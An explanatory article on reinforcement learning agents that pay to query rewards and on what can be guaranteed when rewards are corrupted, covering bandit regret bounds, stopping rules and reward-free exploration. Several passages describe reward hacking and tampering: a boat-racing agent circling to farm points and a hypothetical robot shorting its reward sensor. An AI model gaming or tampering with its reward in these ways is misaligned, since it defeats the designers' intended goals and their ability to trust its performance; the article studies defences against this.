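# When reinforcement learning agents should query reward feedback, and what can be guaranteed if the reward is corrupted

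## What does it mean for an agent to ask for its reward, and how can the answer be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and it represents how good the outcome was. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees this number after every action, for free, and that the number is correct. But producing the reward takes time or money, whether it comes from a person watching the agent, a medical test, a sensor or a scoring program. The reward can also be wrong, because all of these sources make mistakes and some people lie.

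Two lines of research have grown out of this. One studies when an agent should accept a penalty to see its reward, and the other studies what an agent can still learn when the reward it sees is false. Researchers in both use "query", but not always to mean the same thing.

### States, actions and regret

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which, at each time step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Over an endless run that total can be infinite, so many settings discount future rewards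 by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. Other settings keep the total finite by dividing the run into episodes of a fixed length.

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Each option is an arm with its own mean reward, and the agent sees a reward only for the arm it pulls. For example, a news site has a bandit problem when it picks a headline for each visitor and counts the clicks. The agent's choices don't change its future options, so the problem involves learning but no planning.

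The usual yardstick for learning is regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy in hindsight. In a bandit the gap Δ of an arm is the difference between the best mean reward, μ*, and that arm's own mean. Regret over a horizon of T rounds adds up the gaps of the arms that the agent pulled:

R(T) = T·μ* − Σ μ(aₜ)

Suppose 70 percent of visitors click on one headline and 50 percent click on the other. A site that settles on the worse headline keeps losing an average of 0.2 clicks per visitor, so its regret grows linearly in T. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The table compares the most common growth rates, with all constants set to one except the gap of 0.2 in the last row.

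| Growth of regret | Total after 10,000 rounds | Per round | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 9 | 0.0009 | 14 | 0.00001 |
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 0.046 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.2·T (linear) | 2,000 | 0.2 | 200,000 | 0.2 |

These rates come from short arguments, which Slivkins gives in full and which are sketched here without logarithmic factors. An agent tries each of two arms N times and then commits to the one with the better average. The regret from the trial phase is at most N. An average of N samples is off by roughly 1/√N, so the agent may commit to an arm that is worse by about that much for up to T more rounds, which adds regret of up to about T/√N. The sum N + T/√N is smallest when N is around T^(2/3), and the regret is then also around T^(2/3).

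An agent that adapts does better by alternating between the arms only until it can tell from the data which has the higher mean reward. If it still can't tell after t rounds, the two means differ by at most about 1/√t, so the loss so far is at most about t × 1/√t = √t.

The logarithmic rate holds for a fixed gap Δ. Discarding an arm takes about (log T)/Δ² pulls, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about (log T)/Δ. This bound is far too loose when two arms are nearly equal. With a gap of 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, it is about 9,000, so the √T bound, which is 100, is more informative.

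### Asking, and paying for the answer

A query is a request for feedback on a state or an action. The oracle is the person, program or measurement that answers it. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and also chooses whether to see the resulting reward, at a query cost c. The agent earns the reward either way. In a clinical trial, one of the paper's examples, the patient recovers or doesn't, whether or not anyone orders the expensive test that would measure the outcome.

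Each round adds the reward lost to the regret, plus a fee c if the agent asked for its reward. In some experiments the rewards were 0 or 1 and the fee was 2, so the fee was larger than any reward the agent could gain in that round. A query could reduce total regret only by improving later choices.

Asking for a reward can involve more than a yes-or-no choice. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that pushes a button to turn monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but also incurs a penalty. The process that determines whether the agent sees its reward is called the monitor. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the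 same rewards if present. An agent that treated the missing rewards as zero would therefore be learning a different task.

### When the observed reward is not the true one

So far we have assumed that the oracle's answers are correct, but a reward can differ from what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

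Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use this case to distinguish the true reward, which is what the designers intend an outcome to be worth, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The two agree along most of the race course, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

In their other, imaginary example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward of 1. They describe such cases with a corruption function, which takes the state and the true reward and returns the observed reward. The function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works.

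Corruption in this sense is different from noise. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* puts both into one formula, which in simplified form reads

observed reward = mean reward of the action + noise + corruption

where the noise averages zero and, in the model of *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an adversary picks the corruption after seeing the action. Repetition cures noise. If single readings scatter by 0.5 around the truth, the average of 100 readings is off by about 0.05 and the average of 10,000 by about 0.005. Repetition does nothing for the robot in the shower, where the ten-thousandth reading is 1 like all the others. If anything it does harm, since an agent that takes the scatter of its readings as a measure of its uncertainty will be surest of all about the shower.

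The scoring program in the boat race worked exactly as its makers wrote it, so one might object that nothing was corrupt. The mistake was using the score as a stand-in for winning. Everitt and colleagues deliberately count bad specifications, broken sensors and hijacked reward channels as one problem. This works well for stating the problem, since all three leave the agent with a wrong number, but the difference matters for solving it. The robot can get a correct report on the shower while it is in the kitchen, where its sensor works, whereas the game's scoring program would overrate the lagoon from anywhere on the course.

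### Whether, what and where

Three design choices go under similar names, and each pulls apart two things that ordinary reinforcement learning joins.

An agent can choose its action and decide separately whether to ask for its reward. In the same way, a cook can send out a soup and then decide whether to walk to the table and ask how it tasted. Asking doesn't affect whether the diners enjoyed the soup, so the cook can skip the walk when the answer wouldn't change the cooking. But if the diners are relatives who praise everything, choosing the right moment to ask doesn't make their praise more accurate.

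An agent can also ask for a rating of an action other than the one it takes. For example, a learner driver puts on the instructor's favourite song, which makes the instructor generous, and asks for a rating of a different choice, taking the road through town. The generosity then raises the rating of that road, not of playing the song. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) bases a training method on this idea. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and receives a rating of the other. If it presses a button that raises all ratings, the raise goes to whichever action it asked about, so pressing the button earns no special credit. The paper tests the method in a simulated 3D world where tampering is possible.

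Finally, the agent can receive feedback about one state while it is in another. A hotel clerk who offers a free drink for a five-star review can't sway a guest who writes the review at home a week later. Everitt and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reading there. What they call decoupled feedback lets an agent in one state receive a reward observation about another, so a robot in the kitchen can receive one about the shower. The observation might come from a supervisor's evaluation or from a story that describes how such situations turn out.

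The word "decoupled" covers both of the last two designs. Uesato and colleagues use it for any learning from feedback on a state and action other than the current ones, and they regard feedback on a random state as the fully decoupled extreme. None of the three basic models combines all the choices:

| Model | Does the agent choose when to ask? | What the feedback concerns | Where the agent receives it |
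|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Yes, for a fee | The action just taken | On the spot |
| Uesato and colleagues | No, it asks at every step | An independently drawn action in the same state | Wherever the action taken has led |
| Everitt and colleagues, decoupled feedback | No, feedback comes at every step | A randomly drawn state | In whatever state the agent is in |

The setup in the first row saves money but doesn't protect the agent against a false answer. For example, the robot in the shower still gets a false reading of 1 after paying the fee.

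### What a guarantee assumes about the oracle

Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can reliably do well if any reward may be wrong in any way, so every guarantee against false rewards must assume some limit on how the oracle can fail. Five assumptions cover most of the results.

- The oracle is always truthful when it answers. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing. They adopt this to rule out pathological cases, such as a monitor that returns zero every time.
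- The oracle is wrong in a few states. Everitt and colleagues allow at most q corrupt states and let the designers declare some others safe, for example those in which the agent is back in the laboratory. They set no limit on how wrong a corrupt state can be.
- The oracle's answers shift equally for all queries. Uesato and colleagues let the agent's situation add any fixed amount to the rating, however large, provided that the amount is the same whichever action the query concerns. Comparisons between actions then survive.
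- An adversary alters the answers within a total budget. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, take the largest change to any arm's reward in each round and require these changes to sum to at most C. With rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of 50 allows 50 complete reversals or 500 changes of 0.1.
- The oracle is fully trustworthy at a price. In the model of Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, the agent sees a possibly false reward in every round for free and can pay for a guaranteed true one, by way of an audit or a secure channel. This is verification, and the fee buys something different from the fee in active reinforcement learning, where the agent pays to see any reward at all.

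In the budget model, Rangi and colleagues count regret in true rewards, while Lykouris and colleagues count it in the altered rewards, on the view that the agent actually collects them. The two counts differ by at most 2C, because corruption can change the best arm's total by at most C and the agent's total by at most C.

A truthful oracle trivially satisfies the three conditions after it, but those three do not imply one another. The shower is a single bad state, but a robot that stays there uses up any fixed budget. Its sensor also shows the maximum for everything, so it does not shift all answers equally. The rating button does shift all answers equally, and it may work in every room of the house. In click fraud, the leading example of Lykouris and colleagues, bots repeatedly call up an advertisement without clicking, to make it look unpopular and help a competitor. The bots may have a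 limited budget, but they can target any advertisement, and they shift the answers as unequally as they can. A proof that an algorithm works against the bots therefore does not guarantee that it works in the shower.

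## When is one more reward observation worth its cost?

Suppose a medical trial compares two cheap treatments, and having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two look almost equally good. Schulze and Evans (2018) use this example in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* to ask when a trial should stop paying for evaluations. Future patients will receive one of the treatments either way, so another evaluation helps only if it improves the choice between them. Its value therefore depends on how different the treatments might still be and how many patients are still to come.

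Krueger and colleagues, who first presented this problem at a workshop in 2016, call it active reinforcement learning. With a query cost of c, the agent's regret in a bandit is the expected value of

Σ (μ* − rₜ + c·qₜ)

where rₜ is the reward in round t, seen or unseen, and qₜ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. With c = 0 this is an ordinary bandit. If c is large enough, the agent should never ask and should pick whatever looked best beforehand. The difficult cases lie in between.

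### Why the usual exploration methods never ask

Many bandit algorithms rely on optimism. The agent assumes each arm has the highest mean reward consistent with the data and pulls the arm that then looks best, so it keeps trying arms it is unsure about. But it also plans as if these optimistic estimates were correct, so it sees no reason to incur the cost of observing a reward. Thompson sampling has the same flaw, because the agent draws one possible set of mean rewards at random, with probabilities that reflect the data, and acts as if that set were correct. Schulze and Evans point out that both kinds of agent would never query the reward, and so would never learn anything.

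An agent can't learn by simple trial and error whether asking to see the reward is worthwhile. Asking always lowers an action's immediate result by the query cost c, so an agent that learns the value of each option from its immediate results learns to avoid asking.

A more promising idea is to calculate how much one more observation would improve the agent's next choice, and compare that improvement over the remaining rounds with the fee. But the agent has to value observations in batches, because a single one rarely changes which arm looks best. Say the agent has seen 70 successes in 100 pulls of one arm and 60 in 100 pulls of another. No single result can reverse that order, so an agent that values only one observation at a time calculates a value of zero and stops. Yet there is still roughly a 7 percent chance that the second arm is better, and a few hundred more results might reveal it.

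### Ask first, then stop for good

In a bandit with fixed mean rewards, the agent should make all its reward queries at the start. Krueger and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't query in one round enters the next with the same information and one fewer round in which to use what a query might teach it. If a query wasn't worth its cost in the earlier round, it is therefore worth even less in the later one.

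*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for agents that have a limited number of queries instead of a fee. In a bandit, for any strategy that queries at most B times, there is one with the same expected regret that queries in exactly the first B rounds, so the agent only needs to decide when to stop querying.

### How much the fee costs in the long run

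The agent faces the same trade-off as one that tries each arm a fixed number of times and then commits, except that each trial now costs c. If it divides m queries equally among K arms, each arm's average is off by about √(K/m). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total loss is

c·m + T·√(K/m)

More queries raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of queries,

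m = (T·√K / 2c)^(2/3)

and the total loss is then about 1.9·(cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The table shows the trade-off for two arms, a fee of 1 and a million rounds.

| Queries | Fees | Loss from choosing the wrong arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44,700 | 45,700 |
| 7,900 | 7,900 | 15,900 | 23,800 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 8,200 | 38,200 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 104,500 |

The best plan is to query the reward about 7,900 times, in fewer than 1 percent of the rounds, which gives a total loss near 24,000. In an ordinary bandit with free observations, the corresponding loss is √(KT), or about 1,400.

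The difference comes from arms that are nearly equal. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses little reward by comparing them, because either arm is nearly as good as the other. In an active bandit, each observation also costs c, however small the gap between the arms.

*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than this rate, c^(1/3)·T^(2/3), in the worst case. The proof uses coins as arms, with a reward of 1 for heads. All the coins are fair except one, which lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε = (c/T)^(1/3). With a fee of c = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, ε is 0.01 and the better coin lands heads 50.5 percent of the time. Finding it takes on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 paid flips, so the fees are also on the order of 10,000. An agent that never finds it loses 0.005 per round, or 5,000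 in total.

The same T^(2/3) rate appears in the theory of partial monitoring, which covers decision problems where the feedback may not reveal the reward. Such problems with two possible outcomes fall into four classes according to how fast worst-case regret must grow: not at all (trivial), as √T (easy), as T^(2/3) (hard) or as T (hopeless). Ordinary bandits are easy, but active bandits are hard because the agent can learn only by taking an action it knows is worse by c.

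Letting the agent observe arms it hasn't pulled doesn't help much. Seldin and colleagues studied this case in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014). The agent pulls one of K arms per round and can see the rewards of as many arms as it likes, at a cost of c per observation. It no longer has to pull a bad arm to learn about it, but it still has to pay. Over T rounds, their algorithm has regret of order (cK log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T·log K), even if an adversary sets the rewards, and they proved that only the logarithmic factors could be improved.

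### Stopping rules that use the data

The 7,900 queries are planned for the worst case. If one headline attracts 70 percent of visitors and another 50 percent, about (log T)/Δ² = 345 observations per headline are enough to tell them apart. If the click rates differ by only 0.001, the same formula gives nearly 14 million, more than there are rounds. But showing the worse headline a million times would lose only 1,000 clicks, so the site should stop querying early. A good stopping rule has to detect either situation from the results so far.

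The mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues compares the price of changing the agent's mind with the expected price of being wrong. It works as follows:

1. The agent estimates each arm's mean reward and its gap to the arm that currently looks best.
2. For each of the other arms it calculates 2·((n + 1)·Δ̂)², where n is the number of rewards it has seen from that arm and Δ̂ is the estimated gap. The smallest of these numbers, rounded up, is m̂, a rough estimate of how many queries in a row it would take for another arm to catch up.
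3. It estimates the regret it should expect if it committed to the leading arm for all the remaining rounds.
4. It asks if c·m̂ is less than α times that regret, where α is a constant that the designers choose.
5. If it asks, an ordinary bandit algorithm picks the arm. Otherwise the agent commits to the leading arm and never asks again.

Step 2 contains a square because the sum of m random results typically strays from its expected value by about √m, so it takes about d² results to stray by d. With 9 observations of an arm and a gap of 0.2, m̂ is 8, so at a fee of 2 per observation the agent would expect to pay 16 to change its choice of arm. With 99 observations and the same gap, m̂ is 800 and the expected total is 1,600. The chance that the leading arm is wrong has also fallen by then, so the agent soon stops querying.

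In simulations with 10,000 rounds and fees of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more reliable across the two fees. Two of the competing methods ignored the fee, and sometimes performed much worse as a result. In a test with six arms, the heuristic was also less sensitive to the choice of α than the same underlying bandit algorithm was to the choice of a fixed stopping time.

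Tucker and colleagues developed rules with a firmer basis. Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ takes about c/Δ² in fees, while committing to the wrong one loses T·Δ in reward. The two are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), which is 0.01 in the example with a million rounds. Their Worth-it-Width algorithm stops querying when it has separated the arms or can rule out any gap larger than this width. Constants and a logarithm raise the actual threshold to about 0.05 for two arms if the designers accept a 5 percent chance of error. They proved that the algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

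Under their second rule, Delta Max Regret, the agent tracks an upper limit on its future loss and queries the reward whenever one more observation would lower that limit by more than c. If the limit is T·√(K/m), as above, the 100th query lowers it by about 700 and the 7,900th by about 1, so at a fee of 1 the agent stops at the point derived earlier. This rule also looks only one observation ahead, but it avoids the early stopping described above because each observation lowers the limit even if the same arm stays in the lead.

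Tucker and colleagues compared these rules on pairs of arms, with a fee of 1 and between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds. The mind-changing cost heuristic committed earlier and was much more likely to pick the wrong arm. Picking the wrong arm did little harm when the arms were close or the horizon was short. Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons.

### The best action can be too expensive to find

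An agent can have reason to stop searching for the best arm even when queries carry no fee. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) study bandits without fees, where a query means pulling an arm and seeing its reward. A problem's query complexity is the smallest number of pulls needed to identify a best or nearly best arm with a given probability. They ask whether an agent can achieve this minimum while keeping its regret low.

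Their proof that it sometimes can't uses problems in which some arms give low rewards, but those rewards reveal which other arm is best. Suppose, for example, that two arms give average rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 and are hard to tell apart, while 100 pulls of a third arm, which averages 0.50, would show which of them is better. Those 100 pulls lose about 50 in reward. An agent that always pulls the 0.99 arm loses only 10 over 1,000 rounds but 1,000 over 100,000 rounds, so the third arm is worth pulling only in the longer run.

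For any chosen d, the theorem covers problems whose query complexity lies between d and 80d. Any algorithm that finds the best arm within T rounds with probability at least 3/4 has regret of at least d/128 on some of these problems. Another algorithm, which need not find the best arm, keeps its regret below 8·√(2T·log T) on all of them. When T is proportional to d, an algorithm that finds the best arm can therefore have regret that grows linearly with T, compared with at most √(T·log T) growth for the other algorithm. This conflict between finding the best arm and keeping regret low remains as long as T grows more slowly than d².

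In active reinforcement learning, the agent's main goal depends on the fee c for each reward observation. When c is small, the agent should care about the reward it loses while learning. Krueger and colleagues note that when c is much larger than the gaps between arms, the agent mainly needs to identify a good arm from few observations.

### When stopping for good is a mistake

An agent that stops querying rewards can't notice that its situation has changed. Many bandit problems have a context, which is information the agent receives before it acts, such as who is visiting a website. If the agent queries rewards for only one kind of visitor, it may learn nothing about the others.

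Efroni and colleagues constructed a simple case with two contexts and two arms. In each round, the agent's query budget grows by one with probability 1/2. An adversary presents the first context when the budget grows and the second when it doesn't. An agent that queries as soon as it can uses every query on the first context, and its regret over T rounds is at least T/4, even though the budget allows queries in half of all rounds. Their remedy, confidence-budget matching, is to query only when the agent's uncertainty about an action exceeds about 1/√B, where B is the query budget available so far. With a budget of 10,000, the agent would query only actions whose value it doesn't yet know to within about 0.01. Querying as soon as possible still works well if contexts arrive at random and nobody adapts the budget to the agent's behaviour.

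Delta Max Regret also extends to contexts, since the agent can check whether observing a reward in the current context would reduce its uncertainty about future ones. Tucker and colleagues tested it on records of articles that Yahoo had shown at random on its front page. In runs of 1,000 rounds with query fees of 0.01 and 0.1, it earned about as much as a regression model trained on all the data without fees. The agent did worse when the number of queries was fixed in advance, because it made more queries than it needed. The contextual version is a heuristic with no proven regret bound.

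Rewards can also drift. In *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Li (2025) allow the mean rewards to change by at most V in total over the horizon and compare the agent with the best arm in each round. With K arms, T rounds and B queries, their algorithm has regret of order (KV)^(1/3)·T/B^(1/3), which they proved is the best possible up to logarithms. For stable rewards the rate is √K·T/√B. With two arms, a million rounds, 10,000 queries and V = 1, the rate is about 58,000 for drifting rewards and 14,000 for stable ones. The agent has to spread its queries over the whole run, in bursts of different lengths, to catch both sudden and slow changes. If each query also carried a fee, the same balancing as before would give regret of order T^(3/4) for a fixed V.

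An agent often can't know in advance whether its rewards are stable or an adversary will keep changing them. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gave an algorithm for paid observations that works well in both cases, and *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extended the approach to contexts. In each round, their agent observes arms with a probability that balances the fee against the error in its estimates. If rewards are stable, the agent soon pulls the best arm almost every time and rarely pays for observations, but it keeps paying if an adversary keeps changing the rewards.

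Baudry and colleagues proved that regret then grows as T^(2/3) against an adversary, but only logarithmically when rewards are stable and the gaps are fixed. In the stable case, the fees must be of order c·K·d·(log T)/Δ² on some problems, where d is the number of features that describe a context. Regret in an ordinary bandit depends on 1/Δ. One of their two algorithms achieves the logarithmic rate, but its bound becomes very large if some contexts are rare. The other avoids this problem, but its bound grows as log³T.

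### Which states deserve a question

In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions also determine which states it visits, and the rewards in some states are not worth knowing. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for being there can't affect how anyone should play. Krueger and colleagues call such states unavoidable and conclude that the agent should never query their rewards.

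An example is the long-Y environment, a corridor that splits into two branches at the end. The agent passes through the corridor in every episode whatever it does, so only the rewards of the two states after the split can change its choice. Those are the only rewards worth querying.

To find such states automatically, the agent estimates a value of information for each combination of state and action. It imagines a possible environment and compares two plans, one made with knowledge of that reward and one made without. The value of information is the average difference in reward per episode. The number of times to query the combination is then

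N = k × (episodes remaining) × (value of information) / c

where k is a constant that sets how eager the agent is to ask. If knowing a reward would add 0.05 per episode and 4,096 episodes remain, then with k = 1 the agent should ask about 205 times at a fee of 1, and about 20 times at a fee of 10. For an unavoidable state the two plans are the same, so N is zero.

Krueger and colleagues tested this over 4,096 episodes at query costs of 1 and 10. Query counts based on value of information did better in the long-Y environment than rules that treated every state alike. They did worse in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, because the added query costs exceeded the added reward. A method that simulated whole runs to choose one number of queries for all states did better there. At the higher query cost, never querying did remarkably well in the chain. These results suggest that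 it matters which states the agent queries, but they don't favour one formula.

Because only reward observations have a cost, the agent can learn where its actions lead without querying. It can therefore sometimes explore the environment first, then query rewards where they affect a choice. This approach assumes that a query always immediately reveals the current action's reward, which monitored decision processes do not guarantee.

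### Planning questions by simulation

In principle, an agent can calculate exactly when to ask for a reward observation. Schulze and Evans treat the agent's beliefs about the environment as part of its state, so asking becomes an ordinary action that costs c and leads to a state with better-informed beliefs. The best plan in this enlarged problem accounts for every use the agent might make of the answer. But the problem is far too big to solve exactly. A bandit with two arms, rewards of 0 or 1 and T = 10,000 rounds has on the order of T⁴, or 10¹⁶, belief states.

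Their agent therefore searches only part of it. It draws a possible environment from its beliefs, simulates a run, and records how well each choice turned out, repeating this many times to build a tree of choices. BAMCP, an earlier algorithm of this type, almost never queried the reward. Its simulations ended with a simple policy that didn't use the simulated answers, so a query appeared to have a cost but no benefit. The agent then didn't query in the real environment either, so the simple policy had nothing to learn from.

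Schulze and Evans's BAMCP++ lets the policy learn within each simulation, so a useful query leads to better simulated choices later. It also collects several simulated results before deciding which branch of the tree to extend. They tested BAMCP and BAMCP++ on two arms that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, with a query fee of 0.5, up to 40 rounds and 200,000 simulations. For horizons above 15 rounds, BAMCP++ mostly came close to the score of an agent that knew the better arm but paid for up to three queries, while BAMCP was closer to random choice. At 15 rounds, even 100,000 simulations wrongly rated querying below not querying, because a query is worth its fee only if the agent then plays almost perfectly.

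They also compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods on larger problems. One queries each state-action pair on its first N visits, and the other uses a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic. The Late Fork environment resembles the long-Y. In Early Fork, the choice comes first, so every reward matters. The table gives average total returns after query fees for the versions with a path of length five. Before fees, the highest possible return in the fork environments is 30 over 30 episodes and 50 over 50 episodes.

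| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First N visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random decision processes | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

Planning did best on the random problems, each with five states and three actions, and on the shorter fork tasks. In the longest task, the agent had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations per step, and it did much worse than the simpler methods, which wasted queries at first but had more time to use what they had learned. The comparison favored the mind-changing cost heuristic, because Schulze and Evans tuned its settings separately for each type of task.

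### The answers must be true

All these results, including the guarantees against adversaries, assume that the oracle is truthful apart from noise that averages out. In the model of Seldin and colleagues, an adversary may choose the rewards, but an agent that pays for an observation sees the true reward. Baudry and colleagues also give bounds for "corrupted" environments, where the losses themselves depart from a stable pattern. The agent incurs these altered losses, and its observations of them are still correct on average.

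If the answers can be false, asking early and then stopping is risky. In the example with a million rounds, an adversary who controls the first 7,900 answers can make the worse arm look better. The agent will then pull that arm for the remaining 992,000 rounds. A lower fee would let the agent ask for longer, but unless it can buy verified answers, the extra ones would come from the same source.

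## How does an agent explore when it cannot see every reward?

In a bandit, the agent can query any arm in any round, but in a larger environment it must first reach the state it wants to learn about. Most exploration methods use rewards to decide where to go. *Beyond Optimism* gives an example where this fails. A grid contains a small coin, a large coin that is further away, and a button. Every empty tile carries a penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The agent always sees these penalties, but it sees a coin's value only after pushing the button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins have the maximum value, so it collects the small one, which takes fewer steps and ends the penalties sooner. Because it never sees the small coin's value, its estimate of that value never falls, and it does the same in the next episode.

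Pushing the button is a detour that earns no reward in itself, so the agent needs another reason to do it. In one line of work, the agent first maps its environment without any rewards and asks about them afterwards. In another, it treats seeing a reward as a goal to plan for.

### Exploring before there is a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes and records where its actions led. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to compute an ε-optimal policy from its records, with no further access to the environment. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward per episode is within ε of the best possible.

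The main obstacle is that some states are very hard to reach. In the paper's toy example, even the best policy reaches one of the states only once in a million episodes. The agent can safely ignore such states. Suppose there are S states, each episode lasts H steps and no reward exceeds 1. The agent ignores a state at a given step if every policy has a probability below ε/(2SH²) of reaching it at that step. There are S·H combinations of state and step, so the chance of reaching any ignored combination in an episode is at most ε/(2H). The agent can lose at most H in reward when that happens, so ignoring them lowers the expected reward by at most ε/2.

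For the remaining states, the method works as follows:

1. For each state and step, the agent makes up a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds policies that get there often.
2. The agent changes these policies so that they pick a random action on arriving in the target state.
3. It runs many more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the whole collection, and estimates from them how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
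4. When someone supplies a reward function, it plans with these estimates.

With A actions, the agent tries every action in every significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could. It randomly draws a policy aimed at a given state and step with probability 1/(SH), and picks a given action there with probability 1/A. The factor of 2 accounts for policies that may reach their target only half as often as the best policy would.

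The number of exploration episodes is of order H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less when ε is small. Jin and colleagues proved that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its reward function in advance needs only about H²SA/ε², so exploring for every possible reward adds a factor of S. This is because an agent with a single reward function needs to know only how each action affects its total reward, while an agent preparing for any reward function needs the probabilities of all S possible next states.

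In return, the agent can use the same records to compute policies for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary chooses them. This is useful because designers often find a reward function by trial and error. If the makers of the boat-racing agent had collected such records, they could have rewritten the score after seeing the boat circle in the lagoon, and computed a new policy without collecting more data. But the guarantee covers only how well the agent pursues the reward function it receives, so with the original score it would still have planned a route to the lagoon.

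Later work changed how the agent explores. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) directly reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward function, instead of using a made-up reward for each state. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) covers environments with too many states to list, where a fixed set of features describes each state and action. Its agent rewards itself for reaching states where its predictions are still uncertain.

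### Asking a person afterwards

Someone still has to supply the reward function, and people often can't write one down. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the agent infers it from a person's answers to yes-or-no questions. The agent first explores without rewards, guided by a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then selects some of the state-action pairs it has recorded, asks the person whether each is good or bad, and plans with the inferred reward function.

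In this model, the person's answers are noisy. Let f(z) be the probability that the person calls a pair z good. The true reward of z is 1 if f(z) is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The agent knows a class of functions that contains f, such as all functions linear in a certain set of features.

The agent chooses each question by finding the pair on which two functions in this class could disagree most while still roughly agreeing on all the pairs already chosen. It adds that pair to its list and repeats. The choices don't depend on the answers, so the person can receive the whole list at once. The agent then fits f to the answers by least squares and rounds each estimate to a reward of 0 or 1.

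The proof needs the person to be reliably better than a coin toss. For every pair, f must differ from 1/2 by more than some margin η. The number of questions is then of order

H·D²/η²

up to logarithms, where D measures how complex the class of functions is. For linear functions, D is at most proportional to the number of features.

The target accuracy ε doesn't appear in this bound. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the agent only needs to know which side of 1/2 each f lies on, and further answers don't help after that. The number of episodes still grows as 1/ε², so a more accurate policy takes more exploration. Standard algorithms observe a reward at every step, and the number of reward observations they need also grows as 1/ε².

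The abstract leaves η out of the bound because Kong and Yang treat it as a constant, but the number of questions depends heavily on it. A person who is right 80 percent of the time gives a margin of 0.3, and one who is right 55 percent of the time gives 0.05. By the formula, the second person has to answer 36 times as many questions.

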